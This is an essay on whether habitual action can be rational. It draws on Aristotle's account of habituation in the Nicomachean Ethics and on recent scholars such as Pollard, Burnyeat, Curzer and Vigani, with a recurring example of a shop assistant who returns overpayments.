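# Habitual action as rational action in Aristotle, Ravaisson and contemporary philosophy

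## What is a habit, and why is it hard to call a habitual action rational?

A habit is a disposition, acquired by repeating a kind of action, to do it again in similar circumstances, usually without deliberating. Most of what we do in an ordinary day is habitual, such as getting dressed, walking to work and greeting colleagues. William James estimated that at least 99 percent of our activity is "purely automatic and habitual". Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) quote him in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on habitual action and remark that habit would still pervade human life if he were wrong by half.

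Philosophers disagree about whether habitual action is rational. On one view, which began with Aristotle and was developed by the French philosopher Félix Ravaisson in the nineteenth century, a person's habits can belong to her reason. On the rival view, which may be called the mechanism view, a habit is a causal connection in which a cue sets off a response and the person's reason plays no part.

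A customer who owes a shop assistant eighteen pounds hands her two twenty-pound notes that have stuck together. She peels them apart, gives one back along with two pounds in change, and goes on talking about the weather. She has done this many times, and she never asks herself whether to do it. Is she being honest, or following a routine that happens to have honest results?

### Habit and its neighbours

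Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, a doctoral thesis on the neglect of habit in recent philosophy, identifies habitual actions as those an agent repeats, does automatically, and is responsible for.

No fixed number of repetitions makes an action a habit. Someone who has gone to the same nightclub on a dozen Mondays more plausibly has a habit than someone who has gone twice, and he keeps it if he misses a week. Whether an action counts as a repetition also depends on how we describe it. If a man who goes rowing every Wednesday goes in the afternoon for the first time today, he repeats what he has done before under the description "rowing on a Wednesday" but not under "rowing on a Wednesday afternoon".

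Pollard uses "automaticity" mainly to mean that the agent does not deliberate about *whether* to do something. The agent may still think about how to do it, as the assistant does if she has to hunt for a two-pound coin. Bermúdez and Felletti add that "automatic" covers several properties, such as being uncontrolled, inflexible or independent of goals, that each comes in degrees, and that an action can have one without the others. For example, people pick up coffee cups from habit but adjust their grip each time.

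A British driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and keeps to the left does so from habit, but we still hold him responsible because he could have stopped himself. Pollard calls this ability to stop or change, for reasons, what one is doing automatically "intervention control".

Not everyone accepts the second feature. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, describes a university department in the habit of hiring its own graduates. Its members choose intentionally each time, but they have stopped considering the merits of outsiders. For Owens, someone acting from habit may still make a choice, but she never acts because she has weighed the merits on that occasion. Matthews (2017), in *The Significance of Habit*, has a longer list, on which habits are also socially shaped, rest on lasting changes in body or brain, and need a trigger in the environment. He offers these features as marks of the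 typical case and does not claim that every habit must have them all.

Four other things are easily confused with habit. A reflex, such as the kick after a tap below the kneecap, is unlearned, and nobody can hold it back by deciding to. Compulsion is harder to separate from habit, because people also acquire compulsions and act on them automatically. Pollard distinguishes the two by whether the agent can do anything about the behaviour. We may resent a smoker, but the resentment tends to subside when we learn that he has tried patches, gum and hypnosis and still cannot stop. Some behaviour is borderline, and Pollard admits that his own nail-biting may be.

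Skill is a third concept close to habit. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that drill produces habits, which yield the same performance every time, whereas skills are flexible and intelligent. Bermúdez and Felletti find this contrast too sharp because habits can vary too, as when a person types a familiar password with one hand or two. They find a proposal by Douskos (2019) more promising. On this proposal, habit is a tendency to give the familiar response in the familiar situation, while skill requires attention and is a capacity to find the response that serves one's aims. Counting change quickly, for example, is a skill that a dishonest shop assistant could use to cheat customers.

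The last is a standing policy, a decision about a whole class of cases that the agent then applies. Pollard describes deciding to get up early and setting an alarm for seven. In the first weeks he gets up because he decided to, so he is acting on a policy. Later he finds himself up at seven even though the alarm has broken, and by then he has a habit. Owens argues that much virtuous conduct comes from habit in this sense, not from policy.

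### Deliberation, reasons and two kinds of learning

To deliberate is to weigh considerations for and against an action in order to settle what to do. Pollard insists that deliberation must be something the agent does in addition to acting, and that it might have ended in her not acting. The shop assistant may have seen, as she handed back the customer's note, that she should do so, but that doesn't show that she deliberated. A good answer afterwards doesn't prove it either. If the customer thanks her and she replies that the money was his, she may be reporting a thought she had at the time, or she may be supplying one now, as people do when they justify the behaviour of babies and pets.

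To act for a reason is to act on a consideration that the agent sees as favouring the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls this a motivating reason and distinguishes it from a normative reason, which would favour the action to a well-informed, impartial observer. For example, if a man goes for a walk and runs into an old friend, the meeting was a good reason to go, but it was not *his* reason, since he did not know it would happen. Some things we call reasons only explain what happened. A sleeping pill can be the reason why someone fell asleep without being a consideration he acted on.

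Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a reason is. On the most influential account, which the American philosopher Donald Davidson set out in 1963, a reason is a pair of mental states: a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, a liking, a sense of duty) and a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson also held that the pair causes the action. On this account, the assistant wants customers to keep what is theirs and believes that returning the note will ensure this. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, sums up the general idea by calling reasons "psychological parts" of the agent. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, say that reasons are facts to which the agent responds. On their view, the assistant's reason is that the customer has overpaid.

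The choice matters for habit. A follower of Davidson who credits the assistant with a reason has to find a desire and a belief that lead her to peel the notes apart while she talks about the weather. A follower of Dancy can find the reason in the overpayment itself, but still has to explain how it was within her view and why her hand moved in response.

Two terms for learning also need defining. Habituation translates Aristotle's *ethismos*, the forming of character by repeated action, as when someone becomes just by doing just things. Psychologists use the same word for the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, such as when a family that moves in beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains. Ravaisson's double law of habit covers both, since it holds that repetition weakens what we undergo and strengthens what we do. Conditioning is learning in which a response becomes more or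 less likely through pairing with a stimulus or a reward, regardless of what the learner understands. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to salivate at the bell. An assistant whose manager gave her a coin for every returned note might acquire her habit in much the same way.

### Three claims that conflict

With these terms in place, the problem comes down to three claims.

1. Much of what people do rationally, including much of what they do virtuously, they do from habit.
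2. Habitual action involves no thought of reasons.
3. Rational action is action done for reasons that the agent has in view.

If the second and third are true, no habitual action is rational, and then the first is false.

Pollard's *Can Virtuous Actions be Both Habitual and Rational?* (2003) starts from the observation that virtuous actions seem to be both habitual and rational. If one shop assistant had to work out whether to keep the extra money each time a customer overpaid, and another simply gave it back, most people would not think the first more honest.

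Both ordinary experience and psychology support the second claim. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, report that psychologists usually define habits as learned automatic responses that are triggered directly by cues in the context and do not adjust to short-term changes in the person's goals. A woman who runs every morning at nine may reach for her running shoes at that time even though she injured her knee the day before. Their most striking case is a group of Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who, on landing, marched off in perfect formation out of habit, although they had good reason not to look like soldiers.

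A slip of that kind shows that a habit can operate against the agent's reasons, but not that reasons are absent when nothing goes wrong. The psychologists' definition cannot settle the matter either, because it makes insensitivity to current goals part of the meaning of "habit". Kalis and Ometto themselves adopt a wider definition, partly because of work by Turner and Cacciatori (2016) on habits that adapt to the situation, such as a basketball player's, and habits guided by deliberation.

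Pollard calls the third claim the reasons theory. It is appealing because it explains both what justifies an action from the agent's standpoint and what makes the action hers. But if having reasons "in view" meant thinking of them at the time, hardly any action would be rational, habitual or not. Someone carrying out a plan she made yesterday, for example, seldom goes over her reasons again today. Defenders of the theory therefore say that the reasons are present to the agent without her having to attend to them, and much of the dispute over habit is about whether they are right.

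The mechanism view gives up the first claim. Immanuel Kant, as Matthews reports, complained that habits are "thoughtless repetitions" that reduce our freedom of mind, though elsewhere he allowed for a free aptitude that makes chosen actions easier. On this view, the assistant's reason may have been at work when she first learned to return the money, but what she does now falls short of rational action. Even admirers of Aristotle show a milder form of this attitude. *On automaticity as a constituent of virtue* observes that the standard picture of practical wisdom (*phronesis*, the excellence of reason that sees what should be done here and why) is of someone who reflects on her options and then chooses wisely. That picture leaves automatic actions outside the main concern of virtue ethics, though no one has argued that they should be excluded.

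A second family of views gives up the second claim. Nomy Arpaly and Peter Railton hold that a person can act for reasons through unconscious mental processes. Arpaly describes an awareness of what is good about the action that is "inaccessible at the moment to his deliberation". Kalis and Ometto object that it looks ad hoc to posit hidden beliefs and intentions in exactly those cases where the theory needs them. They agree that habitual actions can be done for reasons, but think these actions seem not to be because of the assumption that a reason has to be a cause of the action. Their alternative draws on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

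Pollard gives up the third claim. He accepts that people who act from habit often do not act for reasons, but maintains that they still act rationally. Owens takes a similar view. In one of his examples, an author at a party asks Sarah what she thought of a chapter that she disliked. The truth will hurt him, damage her career and do nothing to improve the book. She reflects that she is no liar and, as is her habit, says that she had some reservations. Owens claims that her habit makes sense of her answer even if she sees no good in giving it. Strictly, he is defending the idea that such actions are intentional and free, which is not quite the same as calling them rational.

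### What would make the assistant honest?

Sarah at least stops and makes a choice, but the shop assistant does not. Suppose another assistant at the next till returns surplus notes just as fast and with as little thought. His manager has drilled him to do it because the shop docks his pay when the till fails to balance. Every note he has returned also fits the description "giving back what belongs to the customer", and every note she has returned also fits "keeping the till straight". So we cannot tell them apart by what they have done, however many notes they have returned.

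Changed circumstances might reveal a difference between two shop assistants who both habitually return overpayments. Both could be moved to a charity stall where nobody counts the takings. If one still hands back an extra twenty and the other puts it in the tin, that is strong evidence that the first assistant's habit responded to whose money it was, while the second's depended on the takings being counted. But a manager with enough patience could presumably train the second assistant to return the money there too.

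She must also be able to stop. If the customer waves the note away and says it is for the charity, an honest person notices and keeps it. Someone who went on pushing it back at him would look more like a victim of compulsion. Pollard points out that if she would step in for good reasons when something was amiss, her stepping in would be rational, but this doesn't yet show that the action is rational on the many days when she has no need to step in.

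Owens would ask about her attitude to the habit. On his account, people who act from habit are free because they can judge whether the habit is a virtue, and can act from it or refuse to on the basis of that judgement. The first assistant may never have made such a judgement, but it would count in her favour if, when asked, she stood by the habit for the customers' sake. It would count against the second assistant if he dropped his habit as soon as the shop stopped docking his pay.

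Aristotle's standard is higher than any of these. He would want the action to come from a *hexis*, a settled state that disposes her to act, feel and choose in a certain way, so that she gives back the twenty pounds without regret.

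## How, according to Aristotle, does repeated action form character?

Aristotle explains how people acquire a *hexis* in the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He begins by distinguishing two kinds of virtue. Intellectual virtues, such as practical wisdom, grow mainly through teaching, so they require experience and time. Moral virtues, such as justice, courage and temperance, come from habit. He traces the Greek word for "moral", *ēthikē*, to *ethos*, the word for habit.

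Aristotle argues that the moral virtues do not belong to us by nature, because habit cannot change what a thing does by nature, yet people become just or unjust through what they repeatedly do. A stone naturally moves downwards, and nobody could train it to move upwards by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. The virtues cannot be contrary to our nature either, because then we could not acquire them. In W. D. Ross's translation, we are "adapted by nature to receive them", and we develop them fully through habit.

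Aristotle also says that we acquire virtues and crafts by first practising them, whereas we had the power of sight before we ever saw anything. People become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts.

Practice can form bad character as well as good. Playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, which is why pupils need teachers. Similarly, a shop assistant who keeps every overpayment forms a character just as surely as one who returns it. This is why, according to Aristotle, lawmakers try to give citizens good habits, and why the habits we form in youth make "all the difference".

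The learner repeats a kind of action rather than one fixed movement. Aristotle says that no precise rules cover particular cases, and that people must consider for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. The assistant practises giving people what belongs to them, which usually means handing back a note but sometimes means running after someone who has left a purse on the counter.

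### Pleasure and pain as signs

Aristotle judges what state a person's practice has produced by what she enjoys and what pains her. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if she is glad to abstain and self-indulgent if she resents it. Someone who stands her ground in danger is brave if she does so gladly, or at least without pain, and a coward if it pains her.

The verdict on the resentful abstainer seems harsh, and in Book VII Aristotle describes such a person more gently. The continent person deserves praise for resisting bad appetites, while the temperate person has none to resist. Suppose the assistant always gives back the extra twenty pounds but wishes each time that she could keep it. By the standard of Book VII, she is continent about money but not yet fully just.

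Pleasure and pain are also the means of training. People do bad things for the sake of pleasure and avoid noble ones because of pain, so Aristotle agrees with Plato that a good upbringing teaches the young to enjoy and dislike the right things. He regards punishment as a cure that works through opposites. Adults can treat themselves similarly. Someone who knows which way he leans should pull hard in the other direction, as people do to straighten bent sticks. The aim is to feel things when, and as, one ought, and Aristotle criticises those who define virtue as a kind of calm for leaving this out.

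### How can anyone do just acts before being just?

Aristotle raises an objection to his own account. Someone who does just acts is surely just already, as someone who writes grammatically is a grammarian, so doing just acts cannot be how she becomes just.

Aristotle replies that the inference fails even for grammar. A person can write a correct sentence by luck, or because somebody told her what to write. She is a grammarian only if she writes it out of her own knowledge of grammar. So a learner can do what an expert does without yet being one.

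Virtue also demands something that crafts do not. A well-built wall is well built whatever the builder was thinking. By contrast, an act can be of the right kind without the agent's doing it justly or temperately. Aristotle sets three conditions for that:

1. She acts with knowledge.
2. She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. She acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

Aristotle says that only knowledge matters for having a craft. For having a virtue, knowledge counts for little or nothing, while the other conditions, choosing virtuous acts for their own sake and acting from a firm and unchanging character, count for everything. We come to meet these conditions by often doing just and temperate acts.

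Masi (2025), in *Habit, Choice, and Action*, suggests that Aristotle needed these conditions because his emphasis on repetition could make it seem that people acquire virtue mechanically, or by copying a pattern of behaviour, and contribute nothing themselves. She takes the knowledge in the first condition to be awareness of the circumstances: who is acting, on what, by what means and to what end. That would explain why Aristotle gives it so little weight, since most people who return a banknote know that they are doing so.

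Suppose the assistant is sixteen and working her first Saturday at the till. A customer hands her two notes stuck together, and she is about to put both in the drawer when the manager tells her to give one back. She does so, and this is a just act, since a just person would have done the same. But she does it at someone else's suggestion, like the pupil who writes a correct sentence because someone told him what to write. She knows that the customer has overpaid, but she returns the note to please the manager, and she might have kept it if he had been away.

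Twenty years later she peels the notes apart while talking about the weather. She knows what has happened. She gives the note back because it is the customer's, and she would do so even if her rent were overdue and nobody were looking. She seems to meet all three conditions, if a person can choose an act without stopping to deliberate.

Her colleague at the next till also knows what he is doing, and after years of drill his habit may be as firm as hers. But the shop docks his pay whenever his takings are wrong, and he returns the money for the sake of his wages, so he does not act as a just person does. Aristotle says in Book VI that people who do what the laws require unwillingly, in ignorance, or for some further reason are not thereby just, even though they do everything a good man ought to do.

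Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, examines a similar case from Book III. Professional soldiers look brave because experience (*empeiria*) has taught them which alarms are false and how to use their weapons. When the enemy outnumbers them, they are the first to run, because they fear death more than disgrace. Citizen soldiers, who have less experience but a better upbringing, die at their posts. Even the citizens are not courageous in the strict sense, since they stay out of a sense of shame. Still, the example shows how long a defect of character can stay hidden, because in ordinary battles the professionals fight better than anyone.

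In his reply to the puzzle, Aristotle explains how a girl can do a just act before she is just, but not how acts she does to please a manager become acts she chooses for their own sake. Practice might only make her better at pleasing managers. Masi holds that mechanical repetition is not enough, and that learners form the virtue by actively choosing the acts, perhaps with a wise person as their model. But if the learner already chose the acts for their own sake, she would lack only firmness, and the original objection would return in a weaker form. Her early motives are presumably mixed, and practice changes the mixture. Scholars disagree about whether practice does this by training her feelings or her understanding.

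### A settled state concerned with choice

Aristotle concludes that virtue is a *hexis*, or state, by ruling out the alternatives. He finds three kinds of thing in the soul: passions such as anger and fear, the faculties that let us feel them, and the states by which we stand well or badly towards them. Someone who always gets too angry, for example, stands badly towards anger. We praise and blame people for their virtues and vices, but not merely for feeling angry or being capable of anger, so virtue can be neither a passion nor a faculty.

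Aristotle then defines virtue as a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean relative to us, which reason determines as a person of practical wisdom would determine it. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, it does not follow that a trainer should prescribe six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. The right amount of anger or generosity also varies with the person and the occasion.

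So a virtuous *hexis* is quite unlike the cue-driven habits psychologists describe. A generous person gives different amounts at different times, and sometimes nothing, but she responds equally well each time.

Choice (*prohairesis*) is also a technical term for Aristotle. He calls it "either desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire", meaning that it takes both wanting something and reasoning about it. Masi points out that we form a virtue partly by choosing certain acts, and that once we have it, the virtue determines the ends for which we choose.

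This makes it hard to say how far people shape their own characters. If the assistant's upbringing gave her the *hexis*, and the *hexis* gives her the ends, then perhaps she only works out means to ends that other people instilled in her. Masi reports that some scholars read Aristotle as a determinist for this reason, while others reply that he treats the agent herself as the origin of her actions. Aristotle certainly holds that people are responsible for their states of character as well as for single acts, but it is less certain that he is entitled to this view, given how much he says depends on early upbringing.

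### Acting with reason and acting in line with it

Aristotle's definition of virtue mentions practical wisdom, and in Book VI he explains how the two depend on each other. Virtue makes us aim at the right target, and practical wisdom makes us take the right means to it. People who can find the means to any target, good or bad, are merely clever. People with good impulses but no practical wisdom are dangerous. Children and animals may be brave or gentle from birth, but Aristotle compares such natural virtue to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. A shop assistant who was generous by nature but lacked judgement might give the shop's money to anyone with a sad story.

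Socrates thought that the virtues are forms of practical wisdom. Aristotle disagrees, but accepts that they cannot exist without it. He says that other people define virtue as a state in accordance with (*kata*) the "right rule" (*orthos logos*, also translated "right reason"). He goes further and defines it as the state that "implies the presence of the right rule" (*meta*, "together with"), and says that practical wisdom is this rule in practical matters.

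The colleague with the docked pay acts according to the right rule, and so would a machine that counted the notes and pushed out any surplus. Neither returns the money because of an understanding of why it should go back. The assistant's habit is different if she has come to see the note as the customer's and returns it for that reason.

This distinction makes it possible to call an undeliberated act rational. Aristotle is describing the state from which a person acts, and that state can involve reason even if the person does not reason before each act. Pollard builds on this passage in his account of habit.

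Other parts of Book VI support this view. Practical wisdom deals with particular cases, which Aristotle says we grasp by a kind of perception, as when we see that a figure is a triangle. Someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to produce health than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but cannot tell which meats are light. Aristotle also says we should listen to older people even when they cannot prove what they say, because experience "has given them an eye". In the same way, an experienced assistant can see immediately whether the extra note is a mistake or a gift.

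There is also evidence against this reading. Aristotle says that good deliberation is the special mark of practical wisdom, and he understands choice as a desire that results from deliberation. In Book III he says we call acts done on the spur of the moment voluntary, but not chosen. If the assistant has not deliberated, it seems she has not chosen, and so has not acted justly.

Yet in the same book he says that fearlessness in a sudden alarm is a better sign of courage than fearlessness in a foreseen danger, because it owes more to the person's state of character and less to preparation. It would be odd if an act that is a better sign of courage could not itself be virtuous.

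One way to reconcile these passages is to suppose that the assistant decided years ago to give people what is theirs, and that today she carries out that decision. But this makes her habit a standing policy, and many honest people never made such a decision. Another way is to say that she would choose the act if she stopped to consider it. Masi allows for this when she says that the voluntary actions of rational adults involve a choice that may be "either actual or potential". If Aristotle meant this, he did not say so explicitly, and those who think each virtuous act needs its own deliberation can also appeal to his text.

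### What can acquire a habit at all?

In Book VII Aristotle says that habit is easier to change than nature, but that even habit is hard to change because it is like nature. He quotes the poet Evenus, who wrote that long practice becomes men's nature in the end. Habit can only be like nature, because if it literally became part of a person's nature, in the sense that applies to the stone, no training could undo it. But Aristotle thinks that people who lack self-control through habituation are easier to cure than people who were born that way.

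Aristotle also says that we naturally tend towards pleasure more than away from it, so why is temperance possible for us when rising is impossible for the stone? Part of the answer may depend on how one translates his general principle. Ross has him say that nothing that exists by nature can form a habit contrary to its nature, and Crisp's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* similarly has "nothing natural". Another English version of the work has "no natural property can be altered by habit", which suits human beings better. We are natural things, and our capacity to feel fear or pleasure is a natural property. Habit leaves that capacity in place but changes what we fear or enjoy, and how much. A tendency towards pleasure does not fix one outcome the way the stone's tendency to fall does.

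In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes innate capacities, such as the senses, from those we acquire by practice, such as flute-playing, or by learning, such as the crafts. We must exercise beforehand to acquire the last two kinds. He also distinguishes non-rational capacities from rational ones. A non-rational capacity has only one effect, as a hot thing can only heat. A rational capacity such as medicine can produce both health and disease, because whoever understands what health is also understands its absence.

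These capacities also operate differently. A hot thing must heat whatever it meets that it can heat. A doctor who meets a patient need not cure him or harm him, since medical knowledge serves for both, and according to Aristotle desire or choice decides between them. Many interpreters take this knowledge to be a single power to bring about either result. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) rejects this reading. It proposes that the knowledge is only knowledge of health and disease, and that the doctor produces one of them only when desire or choice is also present.

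Aristotle does not limit habit to rational beings. In the *Politics* he allows that some animals live partly by habit, and in the *Ethics* he says that animals have imagination and memory of particulars but lack universal judgement. His example of the stone suggests a weaker requirement than reason. A thing can acquire a habit only if its nature leaves it more than one way to behave and what it does now can affect what it tends to do later. The stone meets neither condition, since it falls the same way the ten-thousandth time as the first.

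Virtue does not remain open to contraries as medicine does. A doctor can use his knowledge to poison someone, and Aristotle says that in a craft the person who goes wrong on purpose is better than the one who does so by mistake, while in the virtues the reverse is true. A shop assistant who deliberately gives too little change is worse than one who miscounts. Knowledge of the till can be used to cheat customers or to treat them fairly, but justice leads only to just acts. In that respect a fully formed character is more like a hot thing, which can only heat, than like medicine. But a hot thing does not acquire its power to heat through anything it does, whereas an honest assistant became honest by giving the right change on thousands of occasions when she could have kept the money.

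## Does Aristotelian habituation train the understanding or only the feelings?

Suppose two shop trainees both return every overpayment. Colin does it because the manager watches the tills on camera and has already sacked someone for pocketing a note. Ruth knows about the camera too, and she began by doing as she was told, but lately she has started to mind when a customer is about to lose money he is owed. Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, and Colin and Ruth do the same acts. Whether he would expect both to become just depends on what he thinks repetition trains, which scholars dispute.

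The disagreement starts from Aristotle's division of the soul. One part reasons, and another, which contains appetite and emotion, cannot reason but can listen to reason, as a child listens to a father. Virtues of character, which come from habit, belong to the part that listens. Near the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that argument does not work on everyone, and that habit must first prepare the student to enjoy and hate the right things, as a farmer prepares the ground for seed. These passages suggest that habituation trains the feelings and that understanding comes later, through teaching.

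Yet even the lyre-player who learns by doing needs a teacher. In Book I, Aristotle also lists habituation with perception and induction as a way of grasping starting points, which makes it sound like a way of finding things out.

### Learning that an act is just

Burnyeat's *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980) builds on another remark in Book I. Aristotle says that students of ethics need a good upbringing because the starting point is "the that", and anyone who has it clearly enough will not also need "the because". To have "the that" is to know or believe that something is so, and to have "the because" is to understand why. Aristotle then quotes Hesiod, who thought best of the man who knows for himself, next best of the man who listens to good advice, and nothing of the man who does neither.

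On Burnyeat's reading, "the that" consists mainly of correct beliefs about which acts are noble or just in particular circumstances. No list of rules could give a learner these beliefs. She needs someone to tell her which acts are just, but she also has to do them to find out that what she was told is true. A child who has learned by sharing that sharing is just can mean those words in a way that a child who has only heard them cannot.

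Burnyeat uses pleasure to explain how doing something can show that it is worth doing. On his account, learning that an act has value in itself means learning to love it for that value, and so to enjoy doing it, which takes practice. The learner must enjoy the act for its own value, whereas a trainee who is pleased when her manager praises her has so far learned to enjoy praise.

Both trainees would correctly say that the extra note belongs to the customer. Colin believes it as he believes a notice in the staff room, while Ruth has begun to take it to heart. If someone asked her why people should have what is theirs, she might have no answer, and according to Burnyeat she doesn't need one yet. She still lacks the virtue, because that takes practical wisdom, which supplies "the because" and corrects her remaining mistakes about "the that". So for Burnyeat habituation trains the understanding,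 if that means learning to recognise just acts, but it does not teach her why they are just.

Nancy Sherman goes further in *The Fabric of Character* (1989). According to Carron's *Virtue Habituation and the Skill of Emotion Regulation*, she thinks that practice involves critical thought from the start. A parent points out what makes anger or pity appropriate in a situation, and parent and child keep discussing such cases as the child becomes more perceptive. The child cannot yet deliberate, but she can feel, perceive, tell things apart and work out means to an end. A manager who trained Ruth this way would ask her why she had chased a customer down the street to return what was obviously a tip. Carron finds the model helpful but speculative, since it leaves open how a child learns to see what a situation calls for. He thinks a child must be able to calm herself before she can look at anything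 carefully.

### Is that still habituation?

Howard Curzer objects that what Burnyeat and Sherman call habituation includes teaching. When someone tells Ruth that returning the note is just, he argues, they are instructing her, and Aristotle says that instruction comes after habituation, as sowing comes after preparing the ground.

In *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, Curzer (2002) splits Aristotle's three conditions into five components of virtue: identifying virtuous acts, understanding why they are virtuous, wanting to do them for their own sake, reliably doing them, and reliably having the right feelings. Repetition easily explains how someone comes to act reliably. Aristotle says we learn why acts are virtuous through teaching, and he suggests in the *Politics* that music trains the passions. Curzer finds it mysterious how anyone acquires the other two components, the ability to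 identify virtuous acts and the desire to do them for their own sake.

Curzer's solution relies on pain. Learners begin by fearing punishment and later punish themselves, through shame at what they have done or are about to do. Curzer doubts that pleasure could train them instead, because virtuous acts are not always pleasant even for the virtuous. Aristotle admits this about courage, which can end in wounds and death. On this view, Colin is at an ordinary early stage, and he will have moved past it when the thought of pocketing a note makes him ashamed even with the camera switched off.

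Curzer suggests that a teacher can simply stop learners from acting wrongly and let them discover the right act for themselves, so some writers are wrong to take him to mean that habituation is mindless.

### Training the part of the soul that does not reason

The "mechanical view", as Sherman calls it, is the reading that makes habituation mindless. On this view, a person becomes kind just by doing kind things every day, as a person becomes a runner just by running every day. Carron says few interpreters take the view seriously, and the defenders he lists, following Jimenez, published between 1885 and 1951.

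Carron holds that habituation trains only the non-rational part of the soul, but he argues that this part includes *phantasia*, the capacity through which things appear good or bad to us whether or not we believe they are. Emotions depend on such appearances. Aristotle defines fear in the *Rhetoric*, for example, as a pain caused by the appearance of approaching harm. Carron imagines two soldiers who obey the same order to advance into enemy territory. One sees mainly a threat to his life and has to talk himself into going. The other sees a chance to serve his country with honour and goes without hesitating. Carron argues that repeated practice changes how such situations look to people, and so changes what they feel and what they aim at. Practical wisdom comes later and works out how to achieve the aim.

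This describes the trainees well. When two notes stick together, Colin sees a danger and Ruth sees somebody's money. Another thousand transactions under the camera would presumably make the danger more vivid to Colin without making him pay more attention to the customer.

Carron's evidence that people can train their emotions comes partly from therapy. In one programme, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned over nine weeks to relabel their obsessive thoughts, turn their attention elsewhere and do something other than wash their hands. Twelve of the eighteen improved, and scans showed changes in their brain activity. But these patients had been told why they should reinterpret what they felt, and they set out to do it. Their treatment fits Sherman's critical practice at least as well as it fits training of the non-rational part alone.

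Harley's doctoral thesis, *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle* (University of Western Ontario), defends a "neo-mechanical" account on which habituation is non-rational throughout. On this account, the goal of habituation is the state of citizen soldiers, who stand their ground because they want honour and fear shame. Such learners have a nominal grasp of "the noble", taking the word to mean whatever earns honour, and teaching then completes that grasp. Harley draws the model from Aristotle's theory of science in the *Posterior Analytics*, where a person can know that thunder is a noise in the clouds, and so be able to ask about its cause, before knowing the cause.

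Harley's account gives teaching a serious role, which critics say Burnyeat's does not. It also faces a difficulty, because the citizen soldiers fall short of real courage. If habituation leaves people wanting honour, lectures have to turn that desire into a love of what is noble, and Aristotle doubts that lectures can do much to change what people love. Harley can reply that honour and nobility are closely connected for Aristotle, so the change is smaller than it looks.

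Ruth is hard to explain on this account because she cares about the customer's money rather than her reputation. Either somebody has already taught her more than habit could, or what feels to her like fairness is still a wish to be thought fair. Colin has reached the citizen soldiers' level if he could not bear the other staff to know, but not if he fears losing his job.

A more general objection is that Aristotle may never have called habituation non-rational. *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* argues that he characterises it by the learner's activity, which leaves open how many of her capacities that activity draws on.

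### The paradox of moral education

If habituation were mindless, Aristotle would face what R. S. Peters and later Kristján Kristjánsson called the paradox of moral education. Adults impose training on a child who is too young to judge whether it is good. They want her to become someone who judges for herself, notices what each situation requires and acts without being made to. But the better the training works, the more firmly it fixes her responses, and the less inclined she may be to question them. It is hard to see how such training could produce a person who judges for herself.

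In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani argues that there is no paradox, because Aristotle's habituation is not mere drill. The feelings it trains can respond to reason. Aristotle also says that habituation should continue into adulthood, so Vigani concludes that it must overlap with teaching. And if it were only drill, learners would need enforcers, whereas Aristotle says they need teachers.

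She then looks at how parents get children to say "please" and "thank you", a habit that seems mechanical. Parents start by saying the words themselves, often before the child can talk. Once the child can talk, they repeat her requests with "please" added. Later they only ask "What do you say?", and eventually they just raise an eyebrow or wait. They don't lecture her on respect, but each prompt leaves her to work out what she has missed. When a parent waits for a "thank you", the child also turns her attention back to the person who helped her.

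Vigani compares habituation into virtue with training in sport. Expert cricket batters can tell a good deal about where a ball will bounce before it leaves the bowler's hand. Baseball players at Duke University practise with simulated pitches, and each time they judge one correctly the simulation cuts off the next one sooner, so they have to pick up the signs earlier. Such training changes what people notice, and Vigani thinks habituation should do the same.

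Vigani also disagrees with Curzer about motives. She argues that for Aristotle, fear of punishment is how laws control people whose upbringing has failed, while habituation works through shame. A child who feels ashamed of having to be reminded has begun to hold herself to the standard, and she can also take pride in meeting it. Parents who reward good manners with stickers may weaken these motives. Vigani cites experiments, including one on 20-month-old children, in which rewards weakened the motive to help, and she reports that praise does not seem to do so.

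Vigani admits that coercion or conditioning could produce the same polite words. Her example therefore shows that a person can exercise judgement in acquiring a habit, but a parent or manager who relies on threats still has the problem Peters described. She also leaves open how habituation and teaching together lead people to do virtuous acts for their own sake. Pride does not explain this, because a child who thanks her grandmother because she likes being a polite girl has a motive of her own, but one that is about herself.

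### What has to move the learner?

Nobody can get used to acting from a motive she never has. In *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good*, Jimenez (2020) concludes that learners must sometimes, and to some degree, act from the right motive before they are virtuous. She thinks people start with a slight tendency to love what is noble and that shame develops it. Someone prone to shame cares what her acts reveal about her and listens to people whose judgement she respects.

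For the same reason, Jimenez rejects the idea that rewards or pain could condition learners into virtue. If someone returned money at first for treats and later because it was right, their motive would have changed, and repetition could not explain the change. Her view also helps Burnyeat answer John Cooper and Sarah Broadie's objection that learners cannot enjoy noble acts as noble until they love the noble. If Ruth already loves it a little, she can enjoy the acts a little, and both can grow.

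Curzer, reviewing *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that Aristotle gives people a natural head start towards virtue. People who are able by nature to receive the virtues may be equally able to receive the vices. Curzer also notes that Aristotle never says that citizen soldiers are making progress towards real courage. And although Aristotle says that young people who respond to shame love the noble, he does not say that shame taught them to. Music might have taught them, and shame might then have kept them from acting badly. This last objection is hard to answer from the text, because Aristotle says that responding to shame and loving the noble go together but not which came first.

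Shame is not always different from Colin's fear, because Aristotle defines it in Book IV as a kind of fear of disrepute. Colin could be afraid of what the camera will show the manager, or of what it would show about Colin himself. On Jimenez's reading, only the second fear would help him become just.

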